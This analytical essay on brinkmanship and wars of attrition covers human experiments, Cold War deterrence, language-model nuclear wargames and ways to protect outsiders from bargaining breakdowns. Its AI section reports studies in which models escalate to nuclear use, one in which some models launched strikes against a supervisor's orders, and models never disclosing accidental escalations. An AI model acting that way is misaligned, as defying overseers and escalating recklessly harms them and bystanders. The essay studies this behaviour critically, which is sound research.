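Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, found no such shortfall. Their 190 subjects ran firms in a market with room for only one. Each firm received 100 points per second while it shared the market and 400 once it was alone, and its private cost usually lay between the two. A risk-neutral firm with a cost of 250 should leave after about 30 seconds if costs range from 95 to 405, but after about 23 seconds if they range from 40 to 460, because its rival is then more likely to profit even while sharing the market and so never leave.

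In the second half of each session, the median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero. The firm with the higher cost left first in 76% of contests and the other firm in 18%, while the remaining 6% ended at random before either had left. Exits also came sooner with the wider range of costs, as predicted. (The paper counts 3,800 wars, but 190 people playing 20 rounds in pairs make 1,900, so the larger figure apparently counts each contest once for each side.)

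It is not clear why the two experiments differ. Oprea and colleagues analysed only experienced players, but practice made no difference in Mannheim. Together, the experiments suggest that people playing for small sums hold out for about as long as risk-neutral players would, or for somewhat less time.

In both experiments, neither side knew the other's costs. Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman made costs public in a 2004 experiment with groups of three, in which one member had to bear a cost for the benefit of all. In theory, one particular member should have volunteered immediately, but according to Oprea and colleagues, that person did so only 41% of the time. People may therefore fight contests that should never start according to Powell's argument about known tolerances.

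### Risk aversion and its rivals

Risk aversion would shorten a war of attrition, but it is an unlikely explanation for the Mannheim result. Suppose a player values a gain or loss of x euros at −e^(−rx). With a prize of P euros, the player holds out for

(1 − e^(−rP)) / (rP)

of the risk-neutral time. To cut the time by 18% when the prize is half a euro, r must be about 0.8. Somebody that cautious would take 85 cents for certain over an even chance of 10 euros, and few people would.

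Hörisch and Kirchkamp also ran a version in which players entered their maximum time at the start. A fixed attitude to risk should have the same effect in both versions, but in this one the shortfall was only 8% and not statistically significant. This suggests that watching their costs rise made people quit sooner. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the versions could be due to chance.

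Neither experiment measured attitudes to risk separately. In a different game, people shared a resource of uncertain size and got nothing if their total demands exceeded it. Some groups made dangerous demands even when every member had shown risk aversion, so a person's caution about gambles may not predict caution towards a rival.

Other motives should make people hold out longer. Someone who enjoys winning gets more from the prize than its cash value, and someone spiteful gains from the rival's losses. These motives may matter in auctions where both sides pay their full bids, win or lose. Hörisch and Kirchkamp list five earlier experiments with such auctions, and in four of them people bid more than risk-neutral players would. They found no such excess in the war of attrition, so if their participants were spiteful or keen to win, something else outweighed those motives.

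A sense of unfairness can also make people escalate. Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019), in *Prospect theory, fairness, and the escalation of conflict at negotiation impasse*, studied negotiations in which the disadvantaged side could start a costly conflict with a randomly drawn winner. In their model, the further a side falls behind the other, the less each additional step hurts. A side that is far behind therefore has less to fear from losing and may gamble on catching up.

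Oprea and colleagues found less support for the idea that people gamble to avoid losses. In half their sessions, staying in the market cost players money they already had, and in the other half it meant missing better earnings elsewhere. Players behaved much the same in both. If this holds in crises, calling a concession a loss may change behaviour less than prospect theory suggests.

### Crises with private information

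In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) studied bluffing in a two-player game. The first player is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only that player knows which. The first player gives way or stands firm. If the first player stands firm, the second backs down or fights. A strong first player wins the fight and a weak one loses it. In equilibrium, weak first players sometimes bluff by standing firm and second players sometimes fight, so 22% to 56% of games should end in a fight, depending on the payoffs.

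The equilibrium described people's behavior poorly. Assuming that weak first players and second players tossed a coin fit the data better. People responded only weakly to the payoffs. By the paper's estimates, individuals took the risky option about half the time when both options were worth the same on average, and about 34% of the time when the risky option was worth a dollar less.

Some sides were teams of five. When the two options were worth the same, teams that decided by majority vote took the risky one about 44% of the time, while teams that had to take it unless all five members voted against it took it about 82% of the time. A decision rule can therefore make a side look bold even if its members are no bolder than anyone else.

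In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Tingley and Wang (2010) asked 96 students what they believed about their opponents during a crisis game. One player could challenge, the other could resist, and the challenger then had to fight or back down. Each student's payoff from fighting was 0.5 plus a private value that averaged zero. Fighting was therefore as good on average as winning outright, and not a disaster in the sense used here.

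Students inferred too little from their opponents' actions. When backing down carried a large penalty, opponents who gave in without resisting had an average private value of −1.88, but students estimated it at −1.36. For opponents who resisted, the average was 0.86 and the students' estimate was 0.64. In a war of attrition, a side making this kind of error would stay in too long, because it would be slow to accept that a rival who had not quit was probably tough.

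Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) suggests that conflict can instead arise when power is shifting and the sides cannot commit to an agreement. Conflict became much more common in the experiments under these conditions, and adding private information made no significant difference. This supports Fearon's argument about rising states.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) also studied wars against a rising power. High fighting costs almost eliminated these wars, but only if the rising power made a large enough offer at the start. The prospect of a worse conflict may therefore do little to deter a side that expects almost nothing from peace.

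### What mistakes do to Chicken

People who respond only weakly to payoffs should crash more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts. Suppose that the winner of a round of Chicken gains 10 points, a driver who swerves alone loses 10, and each point is worth 20 cents, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. For the last two columns of the table, suppose also that both drivers respond to payoffs as weakly as the individuals in that experiment did.

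| Cost of a crash to each driver | Each holds course, mixed equilibrium | Crash, mixed equilibrium | Each holds course, with mistakes | Crash, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 100 points | 10% | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| 1,000 points | 1% | 0.01% | 3.4% | 0.11% |

A worse crash still makes both drivers more careful. But mistakes make a crash 4 times as likely when the penalty for crashing is 100 points, and about 11 times as likely when it is 1,000.

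Allowing for mistakes also removes the odd result that a driver with more to lose is no more careful. Suppose a crash would cost one driver 100 points and the other 20. In the mixed equilibrium, the first driver holds course half the time and the second 10% of the time. With mistakes of this size, the first driver almost always swerves and the second holds course about 80% of the time. These figures use an estimate from a different game, so they illustrate the effect and do not predict actual crash rates.

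Real confrontations also develop in stages. *Escalation Bargaining* reports an experiment with a version of Chicken in which players could escalate before the final decision. Outcomes that wasted something both sides could have had were significantly more common than in an equivalent game of ordinary Chicken, which the rational-choice analysis did not predict. The University of Nottingham's *The long road to nowhere* suggests this may happen because players get used to each new level of risk, although they would have reacted strongly to the whole increase at once. It recommends bringing in new negotiators when talks stall. The Mannheim players, by contrast, seemed to quit sooner when they saw their costs rise, perhaps because a loss that grows every second is harder to ignore than a danger that has not yet caused harm.

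A closer test of brinkmanship would let players raise the chance of a random disaster that hits them both. *The Brinkmanship Game* (Haun and O’Hara, 2022) describes a classroom game based on a shared risk of escalation, but it is a teaching exercise, not a controlled experiment.

### The nuclear war that did not happen

The Cold War tested game theory outside the laboratory. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that standard game theory predicted a nuclear war between the superpowers. The mathematician John von Neumann saw their rivalry as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither attacks than if both do. If both sides were rational and self-interested, each should therefore strike first, and as soon as possible.

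Support for a first strike was widespread in Washington, but its advocates lost the argument repeatedly from the late 1940s to 1962. Field connects this with laboratory results showing that many people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, even though in theory nobody should. He concludes that deterrence works because people do not behave like the self-interested players of the theory, and do not expect their opponents to.

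Decades without a nuclear war are strong evidence against a prediction of almost immediate war, though not against an annual risk of around 1%. They are less clearly evidence that states care about others. Suppose that continued peace is worth 0 to a state, a strike that escapes retaliation is worth 1, and a nuclear exchange is worth −100. If the state expects the other side to wait, striking first is better than waiting only if the chance of escaping retaliation is above about 99%, so even a selfish state would hold back if it saw a small chance of retaliation.

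Field's argument is stronger on why anyone would expect retaliation, since a purely self-interested government would gain nothing from revenge. Anger, standing orders or confusion can still make retaliation a danger, as in Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Two agents known to care only about future payoffs might lack this deterrent unless their owners had committed them to retaliate.

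### From small prizes to catastrophes

The experiments are a weak guide to how cautious people are when they could lose everything. Hörisch and Kirchkamp gave each participant 12.50 euros at the start, and Oprea and colleagues removed participants who ran out of money, so no one could lose their own savings. As the earlier examples with outside wealth showed, even a risk-averse person should be almost risk-neutral over such sums. Students in a laboratory may therefore behave more like risk-neutral agents than like Kennedy and Khrushchev.

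The effect of high stakes on mistakes is also uncertain. In the table, mistakes become rarer as the penalty for a crash grows, because the drivers respond to the number of points at stake. If fear and exhaustion made people's judgement worse as the stakes rose, mistakes might not become rarer. Participants also played 20 or more rounds and saw the results, whereas a leader may face only one nuclear crisis.

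Differences between versions of the same game probably carry over to settings outside the laboratory better than the rates do. For example, a rule that lets one member commit a whole group to fight should make fights more likely in a cabinet as well as in a laboratory. But the fact that students waited 18% less time for a prize of 50 cents is weak evidence of how much risk of nuclear war a president would accept.

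## What language models do in simulated crises

In the laboratory games, people knew what they could win and what they would lose by holding out. Most crisis simulations with language models, the text-trained systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, give no number for either. A researcher describes a confrontation in words, asks the model to act as a national leader and records how far it escalates. The results are evidence of how models behave in that role, but it is hard to work out from them how much risk of disaster a model would accept.

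### The first wargames

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented nations. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). On each simulated day, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear launch. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences.

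All five language models tested in simulated crises escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare. The same paper describes a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

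Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. Most of the other simulations lack a human baseline like this one. But the models may have been more aggressive because they estimated a lower chance of escalation ending badly, not because they would accept more risk.

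### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), the study that attracted the most attention, reports a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

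Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other's current move. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models had 30 options: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, and 21 steps from diplomatic protests up to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each option a value from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

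In 95% of games, at least one side reached 450, the value of a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. In 76%, at least one side reached 850, the value of a threat to destroy major cities. Full strategic nuclear war occurred only three times. In the table, a game between two copies of the same model counts once for each side, and wins exclude these games.

| Model | Reached 450 or higher | Reached 850 or higher | Reached strategic war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
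|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Payne describes the 95% as tactical nuclear use, but it may be slightly too high. The options valued at 850 and 950 are threats, and a side that made one without ever using a nuclear weapon would still count as having passed 450. (The university's own news item, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the vaguer word "signalling", although at least one side signalled in every game.)

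The percentage also makes nuclear use sound more routine than it was. Games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move independently had a 9% chance of reaching 450, about 95% of games would include at least one such move. A 9% rate is consistent with *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, which reports that even the most aggressive model made such moves at most 11% of the time.

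No model ever made a concession, although a losing model might reduce its level of violence. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of moves. Escalation did not usually make the other side back down, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

The three games in which a model played a copy of itself come closest to the case of two identical agents. Claude's game ended after 7 turns and Gemini's after 9, both following nuclear escalation. GPT-5.2's ran for the full 40 turns, and neither copy went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. One game per model is too few to estimate how often copies would reach disaster.

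### How a side won

A side won outright if it gained five points of territory. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. This rule strongly rewarded escalation. When Claude played against itself, one copy was nearly four points behind on turn 5 but won on turn 7, when it threatened the other's cities and the other made only a lesser nuclear threat.

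In the war of attrition, by contrast, holding out gains nothing unless the other side quits. Payne's game is closer to Powell's model of force and risk, in which a stronger move brings both more power and more danger, but Payne's scoring penalized the danger only slightly. Nuclear combat destroyed part of both sides' forces, and the game ended in mutual destruction if both chose strategic war on the same turn. But the rules set no penalty for losing a city, and every game had a winner.

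Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, an essay about the study, says the models had been reminded how devastating nuclear war would be, which gave them some reason to weigh the disaster. But the study's paper acknowledges that the code never makes explicit what a state should try to maximise. If a model treated its task as winning, losing territory by conceding and losing the country in a disaster would have equal payoffs, and its tolerated risk would be 100% whatever its attitude to risk.

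### Deadlines and accidents

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. It reached 450 in one of the six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne suggests that training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, gave GPT-5.2 a restraint that enough pressure can overcome. However, the scenarios with deadlines were also worded more alarmingly. In one, the model was told that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. In another, it was told that defeat would mean prison or execution for its leaders and that it had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

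Knowing when a game will end can also be enough to cause conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model played a repeated game in which each side had reason to fear an attack. The share of games that ended in conflict rose from 65% without a known end to 100% with one. The models reasoned backwards from the last round, after which nobody could punish an attack. GPT-5.2 might likewise have escalated because the deadline changed its incentives, without becoming more willing to gamble.

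Two of the three strategic wars were accidents. Once a side chose a nuclear-level action, it had a 5–15% chance of an accident that moved the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only that side knew the escalation was unintended, and no model ever told its opponent. GPT-5.2 chose 950 on the ladder in one game and 725 in another, and accidents turned both into strategic war. Gemini chose the third strategic war deliberately.

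The LessWrong critique objects that the reported rates include accidents, which only ever made actions more extreme. It also attributes Claude's clean record partly to luck, and a rough calculation supports this. Claude reached 850 about ten times. If each of those moves had a 10% chance of an accident, and an accident was equally likely to add one, two or three steps, the chance of at least one strategic war would have been about even.

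The accidents are the part of the tournament most like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. A side at 950 ran a 5–15% risk of strategic war on that turn. But in brinkmanship the disaster must be bad for both sides. Payne describes Gemini as annihilated in both games where GPT-5.2 had an accident, so these disasters seem to have counted as victories for the side that caused them.

### Simulations with less escalation

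The paper had not been peer-reviewed when it made headlines, as the LessWrong critique points out. I have not found an exact replication, but other researchers have run similar simulations with different results.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that we learn little about real escalation from abstract scenarios in which models use nuclear weapons against each other. He instead simulated specific conflicts, including one over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames. Sides usually used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war in the region, and that use mostly stayed limited. The simulations most often ended in stalemates, pauses and bargaining amid severe damage.

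Keay is right that a game with two invented states and a territory score omits much of what restrains real governments. But his own setup may have produced some of the restraint he found, because it required the model to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. He also gives no rates, so it is hard to tell how much his findings differ from Payne's, in which strategic war was also rare.

League and Dawson (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* The researchers, from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on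 its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use.

This suggests that the goal matters more than the model's disposition, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot settle the question. Their games differed from the February tournament in both the goals and the form of the moves. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing these two features separately.

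Single decisions also produce less escalation than long games. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend an action in each of 76 crises. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended a strike more often than any other model, but only 1.9% of the time, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

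The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues put the same question to the same model five times with the options in a random order, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. A single run may therefore be weak evidence of a model's tendencies.

### Games with stated payoffs

Models often look more cautious in games with explicit payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested them on several standard games, and both sides cooperated in 77% of Chicken cases but only 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Cooperating in Chicken means swerving, so the prospect of a crash seems to deter them. If the two sides swerved independently and equally often, each swerved about 88% of the time, and they crashed in about 1.5% of games. If their choices were not independent, the crash rate could be as high as 23%.

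In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Twenty scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking, which Affonso thinks is consistent with training that penalises extreme answers. These models seem very different from those in the nuclear tournament. In a war of attrition, the agents in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) also tended to end the game early, somewhat like the people in Mannheim.

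These results do not establish that models are risk-averse, because a risk-neutral driver should also swerve nearly always if a crash is bad enough. Results for one generation of models also may not hold for the next. In Affonso's tests, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% to 57% between two of Google's models.

### What else could produce escalation

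With the usual payoffs of 0 for disaster, 1 for conceding and 2 for winning, a risk-neutral agent would escalate at a 40% risk of disaster, while a risk-averse agent with square-root utility would concede. But several things could lead the risk-averse agent to escalate too.

A cautious model might escalate because it misjudges its rival. If it thought the risk was 20%, escalating would be consistent with its caution. In the nuclear tournament, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff just before a massive nuclear attack, and GPT-5.2 consistently expected its opponents to be milder than they were. An observer who sees only the moves cannot distinguish a cautious side that makes this kind of error from a bold one.

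The wording of a prompt might also push a model to escalate. Seven of the eight models Jensen and colleagues tested chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt included added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English. Changing the language should not affect what a side stands to lose, although a threat to its survival reasonably could.

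The prompt in Payne's games described one leader as cautious, with a moderate tolerance for risk, and the other as unpredictable, with a high tolerance. Gemini may therefore have been playing its assigned part when it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but they may differ in something other than their attitude to risk.

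A model might also be repeating a familiar story rather than weighing a gamble. League and Dawson report that in their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They also quote Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that the texts models learn from contain far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how crises calm down. Thrillers about nuclear crises might have a similar effect, since a quick compromise would leave them with little suspense.

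Finally, a simulated disaster harms neither the model nor anyone else. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the consequences were real, but a model might not act as if it believed this. If it treats the crisis as a game to win, its willingness to escalate is weak evidence of what it would do with its owner's money.

Restraint is just as ambiguous. GPT-5.2 could be mild without a deadline because it was trained to dislike violence. That dislike would lower the utility it assigns to disaster, so it would accept less risk of one even if it is otherwise risk-neutral. The same model might then bargain recklessly over a contract, where nobody gets hurt.

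### How to measure tolerated risk directly

A better test would start without an opponent. The experimenter would offer the model a choice between 1 unit for certain and a gamble that pays 2 units but carries a stated risk of paying nothing, and would vary that risk between questions. A risk-neutral model should stop accepting the gamble when the risk passes 50%, and one with square-root utility should stop when it passes 29%. The experimenter should also try payoffs with a much worse disaster, since people can take more risk than a risk-neutral agent when losses are moderate and less when they are enormous.

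The next stage would add a computer opponent whose behaviour the model knows. Suppose that each round of holding out carries a 5% chance of disaster and an 8% chance that the opponent concedes. With the same payoffs, holding out for one more round and then conceding is worth

0.08 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 1.03

on average, so a risk-neutral player should stay in. A player with square-root utility should quit, because the same calculation with √2 in place of 2 gives about 0.98, and conceding at once gives 1. The square-root player would need the opponent to concede at least 12% of the time. Since the model knows these probabilities, an error about the opponent cannot explain its choice.

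Two models would play each other only after that, with the same payoffs and the same stated risk in each round. Before each move, the experimenter would ask each model how likely its rival was to concede. The answers would help distinguish a model that accepts a high risk from one that underestimates it. The theory predicts disaster in about 33% of games between two risk-neutral sides and 17% between two with square-root utility. Chance could easily hide that difference in 21 games, but a few hundred would be enough to detect it. The experimenter would also need a rule for when both concede at once, since two copies of one model may often make the same choice.

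People should play the same game under the same rules, against each other and against the models. Their payments would have to be large enough for any caution to show. The games between people and models would also test the prediction that a cautious person gives way early to a rival they believe to be risk-neutral.

The experimenter should run every stage twice, once as bare numbers and once as a story about missiles or a strike. If a model accepted a 50% risk in one version and only 20% in the other, with the same payoffs, it would have no single attitude to risk to measure. The experimenter should also vary the instructions. A model that stops at 50% when told to maximise its average payoff has shown that it can follow that instruction. Its choices without any such instruction would show how it behaves for an owner by default.

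## When people outside the bargain pay for breakdown

The calculations so far include only what the two bargainers stand to gain or lose. But patients may die when nurses strike, and a nuclear war could starve people in countries that took no part in it. A side that ignores such losses will accept more risk than one that counts them.

### How outside costs change the acceptable risk

Suppose that a risk-neutral side gains g by prevailing instead of conceding, and that disaster would leave it worse off than conceding by h. It will tolerate a risk of up to

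g/(g + h),

which is the earlier formula for R in different letters. If a disaster would also cost outsiders E, and the side counted that loss as its own, its limit would be

g/(g + h + E).

With g = 1, h = 9 and E = 90, the first limit is 10% and the second is 1%.

The second limit still leaves out the rival. If one side's gain of g is an equal loss to the rival, the two sides together gain nothing, so no risk is worth running once the rival's loss is counted. Suppose instead that the prize is worth 1 to the first side and 0.8 to the rival. If the first side prevails instead of conceding, the combined gain is 0.2. In a disaster, the first side would lose 9, outsiders 90, and the rival 9.8, which includes the 0.8 it would have won if the first side had conceded. The limit is then 0.2/(0.2 + 108.8), or about 0.2%.

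Two equal sides with g = 1 and h = 9 reach disaster 5.3% of the time in the war of attrition. Outsiders therefore lose an average of 4.7 per crisis, nearly five times the value of the prize.

### What strikes, debt standoffs and nuclear war cost outsiders

*Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2010) examines 50 nurses' strikes at 43 hospitals in New York State between 1983 and 2004. It compares patients admitted during a strike with those admitted to the same hospital at other times of the year, and with patients at other hospitals in the region. Normally, 1.86% of patients died in hospital within ten days of admission. During strikes the rate was 0.36 percentage points higher, an increase of 19.4%. Across the 38,228 patients admitted during strikes, that comes to 138 extra deaths, or one for every 277 patients. The journal version (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) puts the increase slightly lower,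 at 18.3%.

This harm seems to have come from breakdown, not the threat of it. Gruber and Kleiner found no significant rise in deaths among patients who arrived in the 20 days before a strike. Hospitals were already under open threat for the last ten of those days, because American health care unions must give ten days' notice of a strike.

Most of the disputes were about wages. At Central Suffolk Hospital in 1999, the staff wanted raises of 3% a year and the hospital offered 2%. They settled on 2.5% after a 17-day strike. Other strikes were about staffing levels, and a union victory in those might help later patients. Gruber and Kleiner cite evidence that fewer heart-attack patients die in unionised hospitals.

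Other studies of strikes mostly find less harm. Essex, Weldon and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality*, pooled 14 studies of deaths in hospital, including the New York one, and found no significant change. They estimated a 9% fall in the death rate, but the range of uncertainty ran from a 37% fall to a 31% rise, which does not rule out the New York result. Many of the strikes were by junior doctors, whose senior colleagues often covered for them. Hospital records can also mislead, because they don't show what happens to people who stay away. During a 2014 strike in Mombasa, deaths in hospital fell by 37.5% while attendance fell by 67.2%. The New York study has the stronger design, because it covers many strikes, compares the hospitals on strike with others nearby, and finds that the patients were about as ill as usual.

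In standoffs over the American debt limit, the threat of default has been costly even without a breakdown. The limit caps government borrowing, even for spending that Congress has already approved. If Congress doesn't raise it in time, the government will eventually run out of cash and default. As that point approaches, investors demand higher interest on government debt due soon after it.

*Debt Limit* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, estimates this extra interest by comparing actual rates with those predicted from other interest rates. It estimates that eight standoffs between 2011 and 2023 cost taxpayers a total of $107–161 million, including $43–89 million for the 2023 standoff.

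These are small sums for the federal government, but they include only the first year's interest. They leave out any lasting loss of confidence and what banks and funds spent preparing for a default. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. In 2012, GAO put the cost of the 2011 standoff at $1.3 billion, as CNNMoney (2012) reported, but its new estimate for that standoff is about $27 million. GAO says the figures are not directly comparable and that the new method ties costs to the dispute more reliably. Neither figure measures the harm from an actual default, which investors presumably thought unlikely.

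Estimates for nuclear war have to come from simulations. Models of climate, crops and fisheries suggest that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and reduce harvests for years. In one scenario, India and Pakistan use 250 weapons of 50 kilotons each. The explosions kill 97 million people, and about 1.4 billion have no food by the end of the second year. The soot reduces food production by less than 10% in India and Pakistan, but by 30–86% in nuclear-armed countries further north, including China, Russia and the United States. Most of the victims would therefore probably live outside the two warring countries.

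The number of famine deaths depends on how people respond as well as on the war. The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food. If people ate the crops that now feed livestock, wasted no food and shared it equally around the world, there would be enough for everyone even with nearly twice as much soot.

### What is different about AI agents

Human negotiators often share some of the danger. A union leader may have relatives in the hospital, and a president could die in a nuclear war. An AI agent has no such stake unless its designers give it an objective that counts the loss. If its objective is its owner's profit, then h is the owner's loss, and harm to outsiders matters only if the owner has to pay for it.

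The owner can't pay more than it has. Suppose it has 12 units and a disaster would destroy 9 of them, leaving 3 for the victims. It can't lose more than 12 in total, so its limit can't fall below 1/13, or 7.7%, whether outsiders lose 90 or 9,000. If the owner ran the agent through a subsidiary with only 4 units, it could lose at most 4, and its limit would rise to 20%, higher than with no liability.

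Liability may also fail to affect the agent's behaviour. If designers score an agent on the terms of each deal and lawsuits arrive two years later, a judgment against the owner won't change how the agent bargains until somebody rewrites its instructions. By then, copies of the agent might have bargained thousands of times.

### Making the bargainers pay

Liability works by raising h. The table shows its effect on two equal sides in the war of attrition if each must pay a fixed sum after a disaster, with g, h and E as before.

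| Each side's payment after a disaster | Tolerated risk | Chance of disaster | Outsiders' average loss before compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 5% | 2.6% | 2.3 |
| 45 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.8 |
| 90 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

If each side paid 45, outsiders would be fully compensated. But each side would then count only half the harm, even though it could have prevented all of it by conceding. To lower both sides' limits to 1%, each would have to pay 90. Half the total should go to a public fund, because victims would profit from the disaster if they received all of it.

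If only one side is liable for harm to outsiders, that side has more to lose from a breakdown and will usually give way. A company whose government imposes this liability would therefore tend to lose disputes with a company whose government does not. The risk of disaster would fall, but companies would have a reason to move to the more lenient country.

Insurance helps ensure that victims are compensated, but it can cancel the effect of liability on the bargainers. If the owner pays a fixed premium and the insurer covers all harm to outsiders, the owner again loses only 9 in a disaster and tolerates a 10% risk. The premium changes the owner's incentives only if it depends on how the agent bargains. An insurer that could inspect the agent's instructions might charge more for an agent that holds out longer. An insurer could also make each owner pay the first 10 units of any claim, which would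 have the effect shown in the table's second row. Copies of one model are hard to insure because they may all fail in the same way, and the insurer could then face thousands of claims in one year.

A deposit solves the problem of owners who could not pay after a disaster. Both sides give money to a third party before they start bargaining, and lose it if a disaster happens. This raises h as liability does, and it resembles the collateral that Tan proposed for AI developers. The deposit can be no larger than what the owners can raise in advance, and they can't use the money in the meantime. It also matters who receives a forfeited deposit, because two equal deposits would cancel out if each side's went to the other.

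Governments can also reduce g. Sorokin and Winter mention sanctions triggered by gains taken by force and commitments not to recognise such gains, though they add that lowering the stakes is easier to recommend than to arrange. Halving g in the example would reduce the chance of disaster from 5.3% to 2.7%.

### Giving outsiders a seat, or banning some threats

Giving affected people a seat in the negotiations changes who decides without changing the bargainers' payoffs. If a representative of the outsiders could impose a settlement before the risk passed 1%, the bargainers could not run the larger risks they would accept based on their own payoffs. A representative who could speak but not impose a settlement would help only if the bargainers cared about the people affected.

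A seat could also expose outsiders to extortion. In the example, outsiders would pay up to 4.7 to avoid a 5.3% chance of losing 90. If they could pay the bargainers, both sides would have a reason to start crises. Representation does not guarantee restraint either. American voters elect both sides in the debt-limit disputes, yet there were 13 standoffs between 2011 and 2025.

Governments can instead ban or restrict particular threats. This removes one way of creating the danger but does not change what the bargainers would gain by prevailing or lose in a disaster. From 1947 to 1974, federal law excluded nonprofit hospitals from collective bargaining, partly because Congress feared strikes would interfere with care. Congress then lifted the exclusion but added the ten-day notice rule. Notice gives a hospital time to prepare, but the deaths that Gruber and Kleiner found occurred despite the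 rule.

GAO wants Congress to replace the debt limit with a process that settles borrowing at the same time as spending and taxes. One option would let the administration raise the limit unless Congress objected. This would largely remove the threat of default, though the parties might turn to other threats, such as a government shutdown.

An owner could similarly restrict an AI agent. To stop it from threatening to cut off a hospital's electricity, for example, the owner could deny it access to the controls. But a rival without that restriction could still make the threat.

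### Safety measures that do not protect outsiders

Making each step of a crisis safer may not help outsiders. Under the neutrality result for the war of attrition, the two sides would go further, and outsiders would face the same 5.3% risk. The US Treasury's "extraordinary measures", such as suspending certain investments in a retirement fund for federal employees during a standoff, may have a similar effect. They postpone the date of default but don't change what either party would gain by winning the dispute.

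Measures that soften the disaster for the bargainers make outsiders worse off. If h falls from 9 to 4 and E stays at 90, the chance of disaster rises from 5.3% to 11%, and outsiders' average loss rises from 4.7 to 10. Replacement nurses might have this effect. In the New York strikes, hospitals known to have hired them admitted about as many patients as usual, while admissions at the others fell by more than half. The replacements presumably protected the hospitals' income, but they did not make patients noticeably safer, since the death rate rose by a similar amount in both groups of hospitals.

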